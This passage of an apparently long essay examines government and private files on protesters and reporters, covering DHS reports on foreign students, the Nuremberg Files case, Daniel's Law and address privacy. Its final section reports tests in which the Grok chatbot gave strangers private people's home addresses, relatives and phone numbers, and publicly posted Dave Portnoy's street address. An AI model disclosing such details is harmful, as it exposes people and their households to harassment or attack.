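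Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened in Catt's case, warned the judges that under Sumption's reasoning, if the police may store anything that happens in public, they could also store what they gather from social media, facial recognition and number-plate cameras. In 2005 an officer had to recognise Catt in a crowd and write a report. The effort this took protected most protesters, just as practical obscurity protects court records, but cameras remove most of that effort.

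A reasonable compromise is to let the police record public conduct if they have a specific reason and a date for deleting the record. They could list the people near the fence, keep the list until the investigation and any trial are over, and then delete it. The list would never include the teacher's union conference. Police who study a violent group over several years would need to keep records longer, but they could still explain at each review what a particular person's entry had contributed.

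The US Privacy Act of 1974 prohibits federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person authorises it or the record falls within an authorised law enforcement activity. The law enforcement exception is broad. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it does not cover foreigners on student visas.

### Canary Mission and the reports on campus protesters

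In March 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security began compiling reports on foreign students and academics who had taken part in pro-Palestinian protests. President Trump had issued two executive orders that January, one partly about foreigners who support terrorism or "espouse hateful ideology" and the other about antisemitism. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued, and senior officials had to explain in court how they had chosen people. In *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law*, the trial judge, Young (2025), reconstructed the process from their testimony and the reports.

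Peter Hatch ran the intelligence office of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of the Department of Homeland Security that normally pursues international criminal organisations. He testified that department leaders told him to review the names on Canary Mission, a website he had not heard of before, which listed more than 5,000 people. Other names came from senior officials and the website of Betar US, a pro-Israel group. Hatch took analysts from counterterrorism, cyber and trade units because a small team might have needed six months to review the names.

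His office usually wrote a report on everyone it reviewed. This time there were too many names, so the analysts wrote reports only on people who had protested. Young says they wrote between 100 and 200, covering less than five per cent of the people reviewed. AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees'/Cross-Appellants' Principal and Response Brief* (2026) puts the number at about 200. For most of the 5,000 people, the review seems to have ended without a report, though some news reports have described all of them as targets. The shortage of staff therefore protected some people, but it would not do so where a state uses AI assistants to compile its files.

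Canary Mission says it documents people and organisations that "promote hatred of the USA, Israel and Jews", on North American campuses and elsewhere. *DHS used private sources to identify foreign students* (2025), a post on the blog Working Immigrants, quotes Canary Mission's claim to investigate hatred across the political spectrum, including on the far right. Groups that oppose racism have long compiled what extremists say in public, and a Jewish student could reasonably want to know whether the organiser of a campus protest has praised the killing of Israelis.

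The site's critics say it also lists people for ordinary political opinions, such as supporting a boycott of Israel. Mother Jones' *Documents prove the Trump administration arrested students for criticizing Israel* (2026) calls the site a blacklist and notes that its authors are anonymous, so the people it profiles can't ask about their motives or funding. The magazine is not neutral, since its parent organisation went to court to unseal the government's reports. Young made no finding on whether the profiles were accurate and treated the site only as evidence of where officials had looked.

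### What the reports contained

The findings describe five of the reports in detail. The report on Rümeysa Öztürk, a graduate student at Tufts University, noted no criminal history. Analysts attached a Canary Mission post that called her a supporter of the boycott movement and an opinion article she and three others had published in a campus newspaper a year earlier. In it, they asked Tufts to disclose its investments and sell those with ties to Israel. The analysts also attached a news story about the suspension of a student group, although nothing in the story concerned Öztürk.

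The report on Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had studied at Columbia University, noted no criminal history. It relied on news articles and social media posts about his role in protests, including a Canary Mission profile that described him as a lead negotiator for a student coalition. Yunseo Chung, another permanent resident, faced charges over a demonstration at Barnard College the day before Homeland Security Investigations issued its report on her. Mohsen Mahdawi's report mentioned his appearance on the television programme *60 Minutes* and a 2019 incident at the Canadian border unrelated to protest.

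Much of the case against Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, depended on HSI's statement that his wife's father was a senior figure in Hamas, which the United States designates as a terrorist organisation. An investigator may have good reason to look into such a connection. But Khan Suri had not chosen his father-in-law's role, and HSI never told the State Department whether the relationship was itself a ground for deporting him.

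Apart from the family tie and the border incident, most of these entries would pass the germaneness test from libel law. The article Öztürk had signed, for example, was clearly connected with her public role. But officials used HSI's copy of it to help justify revoking her visa. Agents then arrested her on the street, and she spent six weeks in detention.

The reports also gained authority as they moved between offices. Hatch testified that his analysts looked only for indicators of support for terrorism and left the judgment to others. Andre Watson, who led HSI's National Security Division, signed the letters that referred people to the State Department. According to AAUP, he approved every referral he received, and the analysts had copied unverified allegations from third parties, which the letters then presented as fact.

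In Khan Suri's case, the analysts attributed the claim that he spread Hamas propaganda to "open source reporting", which included a website and an Instagram post. State Department officials looked for independent evidence and found none, but deferred to HSI as the specialist investigator. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then cited HSI's assessment in a memorandum declaring Khan Suri deportable. Someone who read only the memorandum could not have known how little evidence supported it.

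Stuart Wilson, a deputy assistant secretary at the State Department, wrote that HSI had provided no evidence that Öztürk had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported a terrorist organisation. He still recommended revoking her visa, which the law lets officials do at their discretion. John Armstrong, the department's most senior consular official, approved the revocation the same day. He testified that he had thought hard about the case and relied on her actions and associations, which he did not regard as speech. Young believed him, but found that he had misunderstood the First Amendment, which protects expressive conduct as well as words.

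### The government's defence and the rulings

The government denied having a policy of deporting people for their opinions. Its lawyers argued at trial that officers had merely enforced existing national security law, according to The Harvard Crimson. A statute allows the Secretary of State to have foreigners deported if their presence could seriously harm foreign policy. He can even act on lawful statements if he personally decides that a compelling interest is at stake. Hatch said his analysts had also looked for violence, incitement and obstruction, which any government would want to investigate.

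Rubio argued in interviews that people on visas are guests. He said the United States would have refused a visa to anyone who announced support for Hamas on the application, so it could revoke the visa of anyone who did so later. He also blamed protesters for occupying buildings and keeping other students from their classes. Armstrong cited the Boston bombing and the attacks of 11 September 2001 to the court as examples of what happens when officials get such decisions wrong.

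According to The Harvard Crimson, the government's lawyers also argued that the First Amendment does not fully apply to foreigners. Older cases give them some support. In 1952 the Supreme Court allowed the government to deport long-term residents because they had once belonged to the Communist Party, though in 1945 it had written that foreigners living in the country have freedom of speech and of the press. When another court asked how often a Secretary of State had used the foreign-policy power before 2025, the government identified four occasions, all in the 1990s and none about speech inside the United States.

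Young ruled against the government on 30 September 2025. He found by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require, that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had set out to chill the speech of foreign academics. He held that foreigners lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens. In January 2026 he declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also protected people who had belonged to either association during the case. If the government changed such a member's immigration status, the court would presume that it was retaliating, according to Associated Press' *Judge warns Trump administration from changing plaintiffs immigration status* (2026).

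Both sides appealed in February, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. The academics want the injunction that Young refused them. They argue that they need it because the government still denies that the policy exists and maintains that it may keep using the same powers. The appeals court has suspended the special protection for members, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a page from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which brought the lawsuit. The academics had not asked for that protection and do not defend it. The government filed its last brief, *Government's Response and Reply* (2026), on 29 October, and the court has not yet set a date for argument.

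The policy that Young set aside consisted of arrests, visa revocations and deportations. The reports mattered mainly as evidence of why officials had picked these five people, and the case may never settle whether HSI was entitled to compile the reports. The findings do show that the policy affected people beyond those five. Nadje Al-Ali, a professor at Brown University and a permanent resident, testified that after Khalil's arrest she cancelled trips abroad, stopped protesting and abandoned an article about Hamas and Israel.

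Student journalists reacted similarly. Stanford University's student newspaper brought its own lawsuit in August 2025. Higher Ed Dive's *Trump admin reignites court battle over student deportations based on speech* says that, according to the newspaper, foreign students had turned down stories, asked it to remove old articles or quit because they feared for their immigration status. Judge Noël Wise ruled in the newspaper's favour in August 2026, and the government has appealed. Old articles are a particular worry for reporters because officials can search them without having to compile a file first.

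### The border list and the White House page

American courts have been much less willing to treat a government file as an injury before officials act on it. In March 2019 NBC's San Diego station published leaked documents showing that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) kept a list of 59 people connected with a caravan of Central American migrants near the Mexican border. Ten were journalists, and the others included a lawyer and many activists. Entries gave a photograph, a date of birth and a supposed role, such as "organizer", and showed whether officers had placed an alert on the person's travel documents.

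CBP said it wanted to question people who had been present during violence at the border. This is a fair reason to speak to a journalist once, as a witness. But the department's inspector general reported in 2021 that officers had been slow to remove alerts they no longer needed, so some Americans were repeatedly inspected without need. CBP had also asked Mexico, without a genuine basis, to refuse entry to some Americans. As in Catt's case, the agency had some reason to start a record but no reliable way to end it.

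In *Phillips v. CBP* (2023), three Americans, two of them lawyers for a migrant-aid group, asked a federal court to make CBP delete its records on them. The appeals court ruled that they lacked standing because they had shown no injury that entitled them to sue. It held that even if CBP had gathered the records unlawfully, keeping them was not in itself a concrete harm, and the three had not shown a material risk of one. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), when it rejected a suit by people who said that Army files on civilian protests discouraged them from speaking.

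Under the European Court of Human Rights' case law, by contrast, merely storing information about someone's private life is an interference that the state has to justify. Catt won although nobody had used the entries to stop, question or punish him. The American academics could sue because arrests had made their fear of speaking concrete. The American approach keeps judges from supervising all government record-keeping, but the remedy comes late, and a traveller whom officers pull aside at an airport may never learn that a file was the reason.

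Public files, like secret ones, can discourage reporters. In late November 2025 the White House opened a web page about news coverage it considers false or biased. The page names outlets, stories and reporters, and sorts the stories under labels such as "bias" and "lies". It lists only published work, which reporters sign so that readers will know who wrote it.

There is a reasonable case for such a page. Governments have long answered critical coverage, and an open reply is better than a secret one because the reporter can dispute it. Private media critics also keep records of reporters' mistakes, and some reporters deserve that scrutiny. A list of disputed claims, with the evidence against each, would be hard to object to, even from the White House.

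Labelling reporters by name is more troubling when the White House does it, because the same administration controls access to presidential events, regulates broadcasters and directs federal investigators. A reporter named on the page has to consider whether her next story will lead to the loss of her seat on the president's plane or an investigation of her sources. It is hard to say whether the page has changed anyone's coverage. Many of the people it names work for large organisations with their own lawyers, and a freelance journalist on a visa would have more to lose.

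### The compiler's power over the subject

The same words from Öztürk's article could have been in a university library, a political opponent's notes, a Canary Mission profile and an HSI report. Only the government could use them to revoke her visa and detain her. Its report was therefore unfair because of who compiled it and what that compiler could do to her, rather than because of the type of information it contained.

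The public-figure rules barely reflect this difference, because Justice Powell assumed when he justified them in *Gertz* that the parties are arguing with each other. Öztürk could have answered a critic in the next issue of the newspaper, but she had no chance to answer Wilson's memorandum, which recommended a "silent" revocation. She had invited people to disagree with her about the university's investments, but it would be strange to treat that as an invitation to investigate her immigration status.

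Contextual integrity comes closer because it takes into account who receives information. Nissenbaum may add how the recipient uses it, but the theory would also need to cover what the recipient has the power to do. Monsanto's scores could affect whose calls a lobbyist returned, but the company could not detain anyone who scored badly.

The argument from power is harder to apply when a compiler with little power supplies information to one with a great deal. Canary Mission could not deport anybody, and it may not have expected the government to work through its list when it first profiled many of these students. Officials have since testified in open court that they did. Anyone who now adds a foreign student to the site knows that an immigration officer may read the entry, and so has to take more care than before to ensure that it is accurate and that the student's conduct justifies an officer's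 attention. The same applies to a company that shares its file on a campaigner with the police.

Powerful compilers also have duties that others do not. If the police could keep no information about protesters, they could not investigate an attack on protesters or identify the few who plan violence. The European judges allowed for this when they accepted that police could collect information on Catt. But because a government has more power than a private critic, it should have to justify its records more fully, especially records of lawful speech. At a minimum, officials should have to write down a specific purpose, check allegations before repeating them, and delete entries on a fixed date unless somebody outside the unit agrees to keep them. The person recorded should also be able to see and contest the record before officials use it, unless that would ruin a real criminal investigation.

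HSI's reports would have failed most of these requirements. The analysts had no definition of support for terrorism, and nobody checked the allegations they copied. Young's findings suggest that even an internal objection as clear as Wilson's made no difference once the State Department had a discretionary power that required no evidence of wrongdoing.

The compiler's power matters less when the information shows where a person can be found. An opinion article is mostly harmless in the hands of someone who cannot punish its author. But a stranger with a grudge, who cannot arrest or deport the teacher, can still do serious harm with a home address.

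## Home addresses, relatives and movements: from the Nuremberg Files to address laws

Someone who compiles home addresses has little control over whether others use them to write to people, picket their houses or attack them there. In 2002 eleven American judges considered two posters and a website that exposed doctors who performed abortions, and ruled six to five for the doctors. The majority held that most of the website was protected speech, though people often remember the case as a ruling against it. The activists behind the material lost because they had made a threat, and the addresses were only a small part of that threat.

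### The posters and the website

Between March 1993 and July 1994, gunmen killed three American doctors, David Gunn, George Patterson and John Britton. Before each killing, activists had circulated a "WANTED" or "unWANTED" poster naming the doctor, according to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Planned Parenthood of the Columbia/Willamette, Inc. v. American Coalition of Life Activists*. Gunn's "WANTED" poster asked readers to pray, fast, and write or telephone him to urge him to stop. Paul Hill had helped prepare a poster of Britton, whom he later murdered.

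Many anti-abortion activists condemned the killings. Some who favoured force broke away in 1994 and formed the American Coalition of Life Activists (ACLA). In January 1995 the group released a poster headed "GUILTY", which called thirteen doctors "The Deadly Dozen" and gave home addresses for several of them. ACLA offered $5,000 for information leading to arrest, conviction and loss of a medical licence. The next day the FBI offered the doctors protection and advised them to wear bulletproof vests. That August, ACLA released a poster with the home and work addresses of Dr Robert Crist and invited people to picket his neighbourhood.

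In January 1996 ACLA presented the "Nuremberg Files", which went online a year later. The files' stated aim was to collect dossiers for a time when courts would try abortion doctors as the Allies had tried Nazis. The website named about 200 people as abortion providers and 200 more under other headings, including judges, politicians, police officers, spouses and supporters of abortion rights. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, notes that the listings included the addresses and licence plate numbers of doctors and their families. The site showed the names of working doctors in black, showed those of wounded doctors in grey and crossed out those of the dead.

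Four doctors and two clinics sued under a federal law against using threats of force to intimidate people who provide abortions. In 1999 a jury awarded them $108.5 million in punitive damages, plus compensatory damages ranging from $375 for one doctor to about $406,000 for a Planned Parenthood affiliate. Awards under racketeering law, once tripled, added about $11.8 million.

### Six judges to five

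Three appeals judges unanimously overturned the verdict in 2001, ruling that the activists had not themselves threatened to hurt anyone. The full panel of eleven then reheard the case. Judge Pamela Rymer, writing for the majority, defined a true threat as a statement that a reasonable speaker would expect its targets to take as a serious expression of intent to physically harm them. The speaker need not intend to carry out the threat or be able to do so.

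Rymer agreed with ACLA that the posters contained no threatening words, but found them threatening because three doctors had been killed after appearing on similar posters. By 1995 a doctor would take the format itself as a threat, much as he would a burning cross. ACLA's members knew this, and one of its directors, Andrew Burnett, testified that if he performed abortions he "would be afraid".

The majority treated the Nuremberg Files differently, holding that collecting dossiers for imagined future trials was offensive but protected, as was calling people criminals. It found that only the entries on the four doctors who had sued were threats, because those doctors had also appeared on the posters and the website kept a tally of killings. The injunction therefore stopped ACLA from publishing personal details of those doctors and clinics with intent to threaten them, but it did not protect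 the hundreds of other people on the site.

Judge Alex Kozinski, in dissent, argued that a true threat must warn of violence that the speaker or his associates will commit. A doctor who says "Stop smoking or you'll die" frightens patients without threatening them. Hill was the only poster-maker who had gone on to kill, so any pattern suggested that poster-makers were nearly always non-violent. Kozinski thought crossing out a dead doctor's name showed at most approval, which the First Amendment protects. Judge Stephen Reinhardt added that courts should scrutinise penalties for political speech in public more closely than penalties for private threats.

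Testimony from one of the doctors, Elizabeth Newhall, supports Kozinski's reading of the law but also shows how much harm the law leaves out. LSU Law Center's *Nuremberg Files brief* quotes her as saying that her risk came "from being identified as a target", and that she feared strangers like John Salvi, who had shot and killed two clinic workers in December 1994. Before the poster appeared, she had felt "relatively diluted" among other doctors, which is close to practical obscurity. Her colleagues and patients already knew what she did, but the poster showed her name to people who might never have looked for her.

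The majority seems right about how the doctors named on the posters saw them. But its reasoning depended on three earlier deaths, so that reasoning would not have protected the first person on such a list. Rymer herself allowed that Gunn's poster might have been purely political when it came out. The Supreme Court has since made threats somewhat harder to prove, requiring prosecutors in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) to show that a speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that his words would seem threatening. ACLA would probably have lost anyway, since the jury had to find that it meant to intimidate.

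Rymer's majority sent the punitive damages back for reconsideration, and in 2005 the appeals court cut them to about $4.7 million, nine times the compensatory award.

### The boycott list in Claiborne County

ACLA argued that its posters resembled a list that the Supreme Court had already protected. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants. Watchers stood outside the shops and wrote down the names of Black customers. Organisers read the names aloud at meetings in the First Baptist Church, and a local paper printed them. Neighbours called the boycott-breakers traitors and shunned them. Somebody fired birdshot at two of their houses. Charles Evers, an NAACP official, told a crowd that if any of them went into the shops, "we're gonna break your damn neck."

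The merchants sued for their losses. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that neither threats of social ostracism nor the recording of customers' names could justify damages. The merchants could recover only what they had lost through violence or other unlawful conduct.

Evers's words were more violent than anything on ACLA's posters, and there was some violence in Claiborne County. Rymer treated the cases differently because Evers was speaking off the cuff and had not singled out any individual. She added that nobody connected with the NAACP had ever broken a boycott-breaker's neck, and that Evers's listeners evidently did not expect it, because they kept shopping. ACLA, however, had chosen particular doctors and used a poster format that had preceded three murders.

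The two lists also differed in what readers could do with them. Readers in a small county need only a name to shun somebody, because they will meet that person at church or in the street. A home address would hardly help them, but a gunman from another state needs one. Picketers need an address too, so the distinction is less clear, though the Supreme Court held in *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988) that a town may ban protests aimed at a single house.

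Suppose supporters of the incinerator print the names of everyone who signed the chemistry teacher's petition and urge people not to trade with them. That would be unpleasant but protected under *Claiborne*. Adding the signers' addresses would probably be protected too, if there were no threat and no history of attacks. Because the law of threats treats an address like any other fact, several states have passed laws specifically about addresses.

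### Daniel's Law

In July 2020 a lawyer went to the New Jersey home of Esther Salas, a federal judge, shot her husband and killed their son, Daniel Anderl. The lawyer had compiled a dossier on Salas that included her address. Her son held no public position and died because he lived with a judge, so an entry that gives one person's address exposes the whole household.

New Jersey passed Daniel's Law that November. According to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025), it covers current and former judges, prosecutors, law enforcement officers and child protection investigators, and immediate relatives who live with them. It protects only two facts, the home address and an unpublished home telephone number.

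A covered person first sends whoever holds the information a written notice saying that the law covers her and asking them to stop disclosing it. The recipient has ten business days to comply. After that, each violation costs at least $1,000, with punitive damages for wilful or reckless conduct, and publishing the address to expose her to harm is a crime. A notice binds its recipient even if the address is still in public records, as FIRE's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* points out. A separate state office handles requests to remove addresses from government records, with exceptions for some voting and property records.

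Journalists and activists are not on the list of covered people, although the law binds them as publishers.

### A police director's house in Cape May

Charles Kratovil edits a local news site, *New Brunswick Today*. In 2023 he heard that Anthony Caputo, the city's police director, lived in Cape May, a two-hour drive away. When he asked whether Caputo still lived in New Brunswick, a police official replied that Daniel's Law protected an officer's place of residence. He then obtained Caputo's voter record from the county, first with the address blacked out and later, apparently by mistake, in full. At a council meeting he named the street and gave members copies of the record. Caputo sent him a notice under Daniel's Law, and Kratovil went to court for permission to publish the full address.

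Two lower courts ruled against Kratovil, holding that the exact address was not itself a matter of public concern. The Supreme Court of New Jersey disagreed in June 2025. It held that judges should consider the subject of the story, and that an absentee police director is a matter of public concern. Kratovil still lost, because the state had a compelling interest in protecting officers and the law restricted him as little as possible. "Address" in the statute means the street address, so he could always report that Caputo lived in Cape May.

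Kratovil wanted an exception for news reporting, which a similar federal law contains. The judges replied that publishing an officer's address can endanger the officer no matter who publishes it. The law also fared better in court because it applied to everyone, since the US Supreme Court had struck down a Florida statute partly because it restricted only the mass media.

The result seems reasonable for readers of the story, who can infer the two-hour drive from "Cape May" and would learn nothing more from a house number. Caputo also said that he rented places near work and stayed there on weekdays. If so, the story depended on where he slept during the week, which the Cape May address could not settle. But the police official's first reply is a warning, because the official avoided the question by citing the law, which did not prevent anyone from naming Caputo's town. Kratovil might also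 have had trouble showing the record to council members once the notice took effect, although they were the people best placed to check it.

### The data brokers' challenge

Most disputes under Daniel's Law concern data brokers. Nearly 20,000 officers assigned their claims to the company Atlas Data Privacy, which has filed hundreds of lawsuits over addresses that stayed online after the deadline. The brokers argue that the law violates the First Amendment. A federal trial judge refused to dismiss the cases, and the brokers appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region.

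The Third Circuit asked New Jersey's highest court what a broker must have known or intended to be liable. On 12 August 2026 the court answered that a claim for actual damages requires no particular mental state, according to Clark Hill's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel's Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement* (2026). A broker could therefore be liable even if a natural disaster made it miss the deadline, a result the judges accepted could be absurd.

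Mondaq's *Managing Partner David Klein Weighs In* quotes Ronald Chen, a law professor at Rutgers, who thinks that reading makes a ruling against the law more likely. Klein puts the chance of such a ruling at 80 per cent, but he has represented companies that Atlas sued. *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal* (Baranauckas, 2026) reports that the Third Circuit was still considering the question on 18 September, when it declined to halt the exchange of evidence in the meantime. The court does not appear to have ruled since.

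Another appeals court struck down West Virginia's version of the law on 27 October. Smalley (2026), in *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure of public officials' personal data*, explains that officials there could sue a company without first asking it to remove anything. New Jersey does require a notice first, and its judges relied heavily on that in Kratovil's case, so its law has a better chance of surviving. If it is struck down too, legislators could require proof that a broker knew it was breaking the law. Chen doubts that the law would still do much if it required proof of intent, because it would be hard to show that a broker meant to harm a judge.

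### Laws that cover everyone

Some newer laws protect everyone, including journalists and activists. Since January 2024, Illinois has let people sue someone who deliberately publishes their personal details without consent, if the publisher intended harm or recklessly ignored certain risks of it, and serious harm followed. The statute exempts constitutionally protected speech. In December 2024, Australia made it a crime to publish personal details online in a way that a reasonable person would consider menacing or harassing.

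These laws require evidence about the publisher's purpose or method, whereas a judge in New Jersey only has to send a letter. They also do little about unpublished files. The incinerator's operator could keep the teacher's address for years without breaking either law, unless someone there passed it on.

Adding journalists to Daniel's Law would be difficult, because the state would have to decide who counts as one. The water reporter would qualify, but a campaigner with a newsletter might not. Letting anyone demand removal from data brokers would be simpler. California has begun to do this through a single deletion request that goes to every registered broker, but the request does not cover information from public records, the source of many addresses.

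### Addresses that are already available elsewhere

Until 2022, Facebook and Instagram let people post someone's home address if it was "publicly available", meaning it appeared in public records or at least five news outlets had published it. Meta, which owns both, asked for advice on the rule from its Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that it funds to review its content decisions.

In February 2022 the Board advised Meta to drop the exception. It reasoned that an address in a register or an old article reaches few people, while a post can bring it to a large and angry audience, and that the harm is hard to undo. It recommended that Meta allow pictures of the outside of a house when the property is the subject of a news story, unless they are posted to organise a protest against the resident. It also recommended letting people organise protests at state-owned official residences.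 That April, Meta agreed to end the exception and accepted both recommendations on what to allow.

Posting an address on Facebook beside a furious comment puts it in front of the people most likely to misuse it, even if newspapers printed it years before anybody was angry with the person who lives there. A fair objection to the Board's advice is that deleting an address from Facebook may achieve little if five newspapers have printed it, and the US Supreme Court used similar reasoning to protect the newspaper in the Florida case. But that case was about whom the state may punish, and the Board was advising a company on what to host. The exception for published addresses would make even less sense now that chatbots such as Grok can retrieve an address on request.

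A dispute from the previous year shows why the allowance for pictures matters. In April 2021 the *New York Post* reported that Patrisse Cullors, a co-founder of Black Lives Matter, had bought four homes for about $3.2 million. Facebook stopped people from sharing the article, citing its privacy rules, although the newspaper said it had printed no addresses. The Black Lives Matter foundation denied that its money had paid for the houses. Donors had good reason to ask whether it had, and they needed only the total price and a few approximate locations to do so. Blocking a whole article to protect an address can shield an activist from legitimate scrutiny.

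### A reporter's movements and her sources

Unlike a home address, a record of someone's movements can show whom they meet. In December 2022 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, admitted that employees had improperly obtained the data of two journalists, Emily Baker-White and Cristina Criddle, and of a few people connected with them. The employees were trying to find out who was leaking company information. They used the reporters' IP addresses, which roughly indicate a device's location, to check whether the reporters had been near any ByteDance staff. They found no leaker, and ByteDance dismissed four employees over the incident.

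*Forbes* had reported in October that a ByteDance team planned to monitor the locations of specific Americans, which TikTok disputed. Criddle later said her TikTok account was in her cat's name, which had not protected her.

The method works because a meeting puts two people in one place. If the water reporter's phone and a procurement official's phone are both in a café across town every second Thursday, anyone with the location data can guess that he is her source without reading a message. She may have agreed never to name him, but her movements can still identify him. The guess may also be wrong. Somebody who lives above the café would match just as well, and an employer looking for a leaker might dismiss him.

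An activist's movements can reveal the other members of a group. Recording the teacher's Tuesday meetings exposes everyone who comes to his kitchen, including people who have never spoken in public. A file can fairly record that he will speak at a hearing on 4 May, since he has announced it and wants people to come, but not where he parks or which way he walks home. The licence plates in the Nuremberg Files let strangers recognise a doctor's car, or a relative's, anywhere it went.

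### Evidence of harm offline

People sometimes attack journalists at home. In September 2022 Robert Telles, an elected official in Las Vegas, stabbed the reporter Jeff German to death outside German's house. German had written about turmoil in Telles's office, and Telles had lost his bid for re-election. Such murders are rare in the United States, so they are weak evidence of how often online exposure leads to lesser attacks.

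In late 2020, UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists surveyed 901 journalists in 125 countries. Of the 714 women, 73 per cent had experienced online violence in their work, and 20 per cent said they had been attacked or abused offline in connection with it. *Tipping Point*, a survey UN Women published in December 2025, covered women journalists, activists and other public communicators in 119 countries. Of the women journalists, 42 per cent reported offline harm linked to online violence.

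The increase is alarming, but neither survey used a random sample, and women who had been attacked may have been more likely to respond, so some of the difference may come from who answered. Respondents also judged for themselves whether the online and offline abuse were connected. "Online violence" covers threats, hacking and smears as well as doxxing, so the figures don't show how many attackers relied on a published address. The surveys support the claim that online abuse and offline attacks often go together, but they can't be used to estimate how much danger is created by adding an address to a file.

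The doctors' case is better evidence for a different point, that exposure does harm even if no attack follows. Crist stopped practising medicine for a while because he feared for his life. A reporter who moves house or drops a subject after somebody posts her address is also harmed.

### Reporting on a house without its number

Where somebody lives can still be news, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) and other media organisations argued in a brief against West Virginia's law. They cited stories about a Californian police chief who allegedly commuted from Idaho, a Texas attorney general who claimed three homes as his primary residence, and house transfers by a Michigan judge who was later sentenced for bank fraud. In each story, the location or ownership of a house was relevant to whether an official had met a duty or told the truth.

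Nearly all of these examples concern people in office. The teacher and the water reporter have no duty to live anywhere in particular, so their homes are relevant only if something they have said or done makes them so. The teacher's home might be relevant if he falsely claimed to live beside the incinerator, or if the campaign's donations had paid for his new kitchen. The reporter's home might be relevant if she owned land that a water contract would make more valuable.

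Even then, a writer can usually report the finding and leave out the street number. Naming the teacher's town is enough to disprove a claim that he lives beside the site. For a property story, the price, the year of purchase and the name on the deed are normally enough. A reporter can say that she checked the land register, and publish the deed with the address blacked out. Photographs need the same care, because a distinctive front door may let someone find the house on a mapping site.

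Newsrooms already edit in this way. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press mentions a story about whether a West Virginia politician ran an Instagram account, in which the reporters did not print any part of the telephone number associated with it. The organisation argues that editors, not legislators, should make these choices. That is a good reason to distrust broad bans on publication, but it assumes that an editor will think about each detail before it is published, and nobody does that for most entries in a private file or for a data broker's listings.

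Sometimes the exact location is central to the story, for instance if the reporter's land lies on the route of a planned pipeline. A map of the route with the affected parcels marked would show the conflict of interest without revealing which one she lives on. If readers could not understand the conflict without knowing that the parcel is her home, an editor might have to identify it, but should warn her before publication so that she can take precautions.

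## Chatbots that give out home addresses: the Grok tests

In December 2025 the news site Futurism found that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would often give a person's home address to any stranger who typed that person's name and the word "address". No editor decided to release these addresses, as one would before a newspaper printed them.

### The test of 33 names

Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, reports that Futurism put 33 names into the free web version of Grok, all of people who were not public figures. Ten answers gave the person's current home address, seven gave a former one and four gave the address of a workplace. About a dozen gave addresses and other details of somebody else, often in a list of people with similar names. Grok flatly refused only once. (These figures add up to 34, so either one answer fell into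 two groups or "a dozen" is approximate.)

The reporters asked only for addresses, but Grok often added current phone numbers, email addresses, and the names and addresses of relatives. One answer named several of a person's children. The Bonus Eventus profiles of pesticide critics included similar family and household information, although v-Fluence, unlike Grok, had to choose whom to profile.

ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all declined similar requests, citing privacy. xAI did not respond to Futurism's request for comment. xAI's terms of service prohibited people from using Grok to violate someone's privacy, which put the responsibility on users. Its model card, a document describing how a system should behave, listed certain classes of harmful request that filters would reject, but requests for personal information were not among them.

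The test can't show how often Grok gives out correct addresses. Even if the 33 names had been a random sample, ten correct addresses would be compatible with a true rate from about 17 to 47 per cent. The article doesn't explain how the reporters chose the names or how many they tried on Grok's rivals. They had to be able to check the answers, so they may have picked people they knew, who might be easier or harder to find than most. They also tested Grok at only one point in time. The near-absence of refusals is stronger evidence because it depends much less on the choice of names. If Grok had been refusing most requests of this kind, a single refusal in 33 attempts would have been extremely unlikely.

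### Dave Portnoy's mailbox

None of those 33 people was a public figure. Dave Portnoy, who founded the sports media company Barstool Sports, is a partly public person, although he is far more famous than the water reporter or the chemistry teacher. In late November 2025 he posted a photograph on X of his front lawn in Florida, which somebody had vandalised as part of a football rivalry. The photograph showed an unusual mailbox but no address. A user who liked the mailbox asked Grok where it was, and on 29 November Grok publicly replied with a street address. Wilkins found in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address* that X had counted more than 1.3 million views and that the reply was still online.

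The address seems to have been right. Wilkins compared the photograph with Google's street-level images and thought they showed the same yard, though he acknowledged that Grok might have exposed another household. The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported on Portnoy's $28 million house, but Wilkins cites that report only to confirm the town. As with the police director in Cape May, people who followed the news already knew roughly where Portnoy lived, and the new information was the street address.

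Portnoy's fame makes some facts about the house fair to report. Many people are curious about what he paid and which town he chose, and he had shown them the lawn himself. But showing people a lawn is different from telling them how to get there, and fame increases the number of people who might turn up. Earlier that month, FanBuzz's *Dave Portnoy reveals he now has 24/7 home security* reported that he was paying for round-the-clock guards because of growing threats. He worried that online comments could set off an unstable stranger, and said "It only takes one." The water reporter has far fewer enemies, but she can't afford guards. Neither person's public role gives anyone a reason to have their house number.

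Earlier publication is also a weak excuse for repeating an address. Musk used it in October 2026, after he posted a screenshot of a Lego order that a Grok shopping bot had placed for him. The screenshot included a mailing address and the order number, and indy100's *Elon Musk mocked after appearing to dox himself* quotes a stranger who claimed to have cancelled the order. Musk replied that the address had "already been doxxed multiple times", and that his security team received mail there but he didn't live there. The second point is a good answer. If the first were enough, anyone who exposed an address without permission would make it fair for everyone else to repeat it.

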